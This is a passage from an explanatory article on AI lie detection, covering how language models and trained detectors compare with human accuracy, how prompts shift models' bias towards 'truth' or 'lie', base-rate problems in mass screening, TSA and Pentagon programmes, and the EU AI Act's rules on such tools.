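ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, chose correctly in 110 of the same 159 pairs (69.2%) when the blogger simply asked it. Guessing would get about half right. This suggests a current model can find some evidence in these transcripts without special training.

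### AI judges compared with people

People who watched the MU3D videos were right 51.8% of the time, according to Philosophy bear, so most trained detectors do better. *Can lies be faked?* notes that machine-learning systems also generally beat the measured human score on Real-life Trial. But the systems, unlike the people, had learned from labelled clips in the same collection, including any shortcuts it contained. A fairer comparison would give people the same labelled examples first, or test models not trained on the collection.

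In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts of 700 statements from five collections, among them courtroom testimony, hotel reviews and interviews about cheating. In half the runs, the models could look up passages from the literature on one of seven theories of deception. Over 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them, about the same as the 54% typical for people.

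The theories did change how often the models believed the speakers. The models judged 88.1% of statements true with material on Levine's truth-default theory, but only 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check. If half the statements were lies and accuracy was 54.5% in both cases, the models would catch about 16% of the lies with truth-default theory and about 72% with the verifiability approach. With the verifiability approach, they would also call about 63% of honest statements lies.

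Prompts can shift the bias in the same way. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models given simple prompts tended to answer "truth". Asking for step-by-step reasoning pushed smaller models towards "lie", while larger ones mostly kept their bias towards "truth". An earlier study by Markowitz and Hancock found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard almost always answered "truth", even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious. AI is not consistently more trusting or more suspicious than people, so a detector's separate scores for truths and lies are more informative than its overall accuracy.

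The 54% figure is also a low benchmark for human accuracy. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites research in which people reached around 70% with structured methods, such as withholding evidence until the suspect has committed to a story. These methods take time and often require a conversation with the suspect, but for an investigator they are a more relevant alternative than a stranger's guess about a short video.

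### Screening people for lies

Governments have used behavioural lie detection before establishing that it works. In 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration began training airport staff to look for 94 signs of bad intent, including very brief facial expressions. The programme had cost $900 million by 2013, according to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026), and was criticised for racial profiling and for starting without scientific validation.

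More recently, the Pentagon has explored using AI to assess trustworthiness. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing tools to analyse text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements. After Defense News asked about criticisms of these plans, the agency that vets people for security clearances said its work on modernising the polygraph did not include large language models, voice analysis or facial expression analysis, but that it would keep monitoring such technologies. It did not say what had happened to other models, described in the slides, that look for "deceptive speech" patterns in language.

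Detecting lies is harder in screening than in research tests because most people screened are probably honest. If an agency screened 10,000 people, 1% of whom were lying, with a detector that judges 70% of liars and 70% of honest people correctly, it would flag 70 liars and 2,970 honest people.

| | Liars | Honest people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "lie" | 70 | 2,970 | 3,040 |
| Detector says "truth" | 30 | 6,930 | 6,960 |
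| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector that correctly classifies 70% of liars and 70% of honest people screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are lying. It would flag 3,040 people, of whom only 70, or 2.3%, would be lying. In a research collection where half the speakers lie, 70% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If its accuracy rose to 94%, it would flag 94 liars and 594 honest people in the original group, so about 14% of its flags would be correct. For most flags to be correct, a detector that catches 70 of the liars would have to wrongly flag fewer than 70 of the 9,900 honest people, or about 0.7%.

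Using the result only to decide whom to interview would do less harm than treating it as proof. But an agency would have to interview 3,040 people to find 70 liars, and it would miss another 30. Human reviewers may not reliably correct the errors, since people can wrongly reject an AI system's confident accusations, as the title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* indicates.

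The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts AI lie detectors without banning them outright. It classes "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when police or migration authorities use them, which brings requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight. Providers must also declare the systems' accuracy, but a border agency could learn little from a lie detector's overall accuracy unless it also knew the error rates for liars and honest people, and roughly what share of travellers were lying. A separate rule bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from their faces, voices or other biometric data, which would probably rule out some lie detectors for job interviews.
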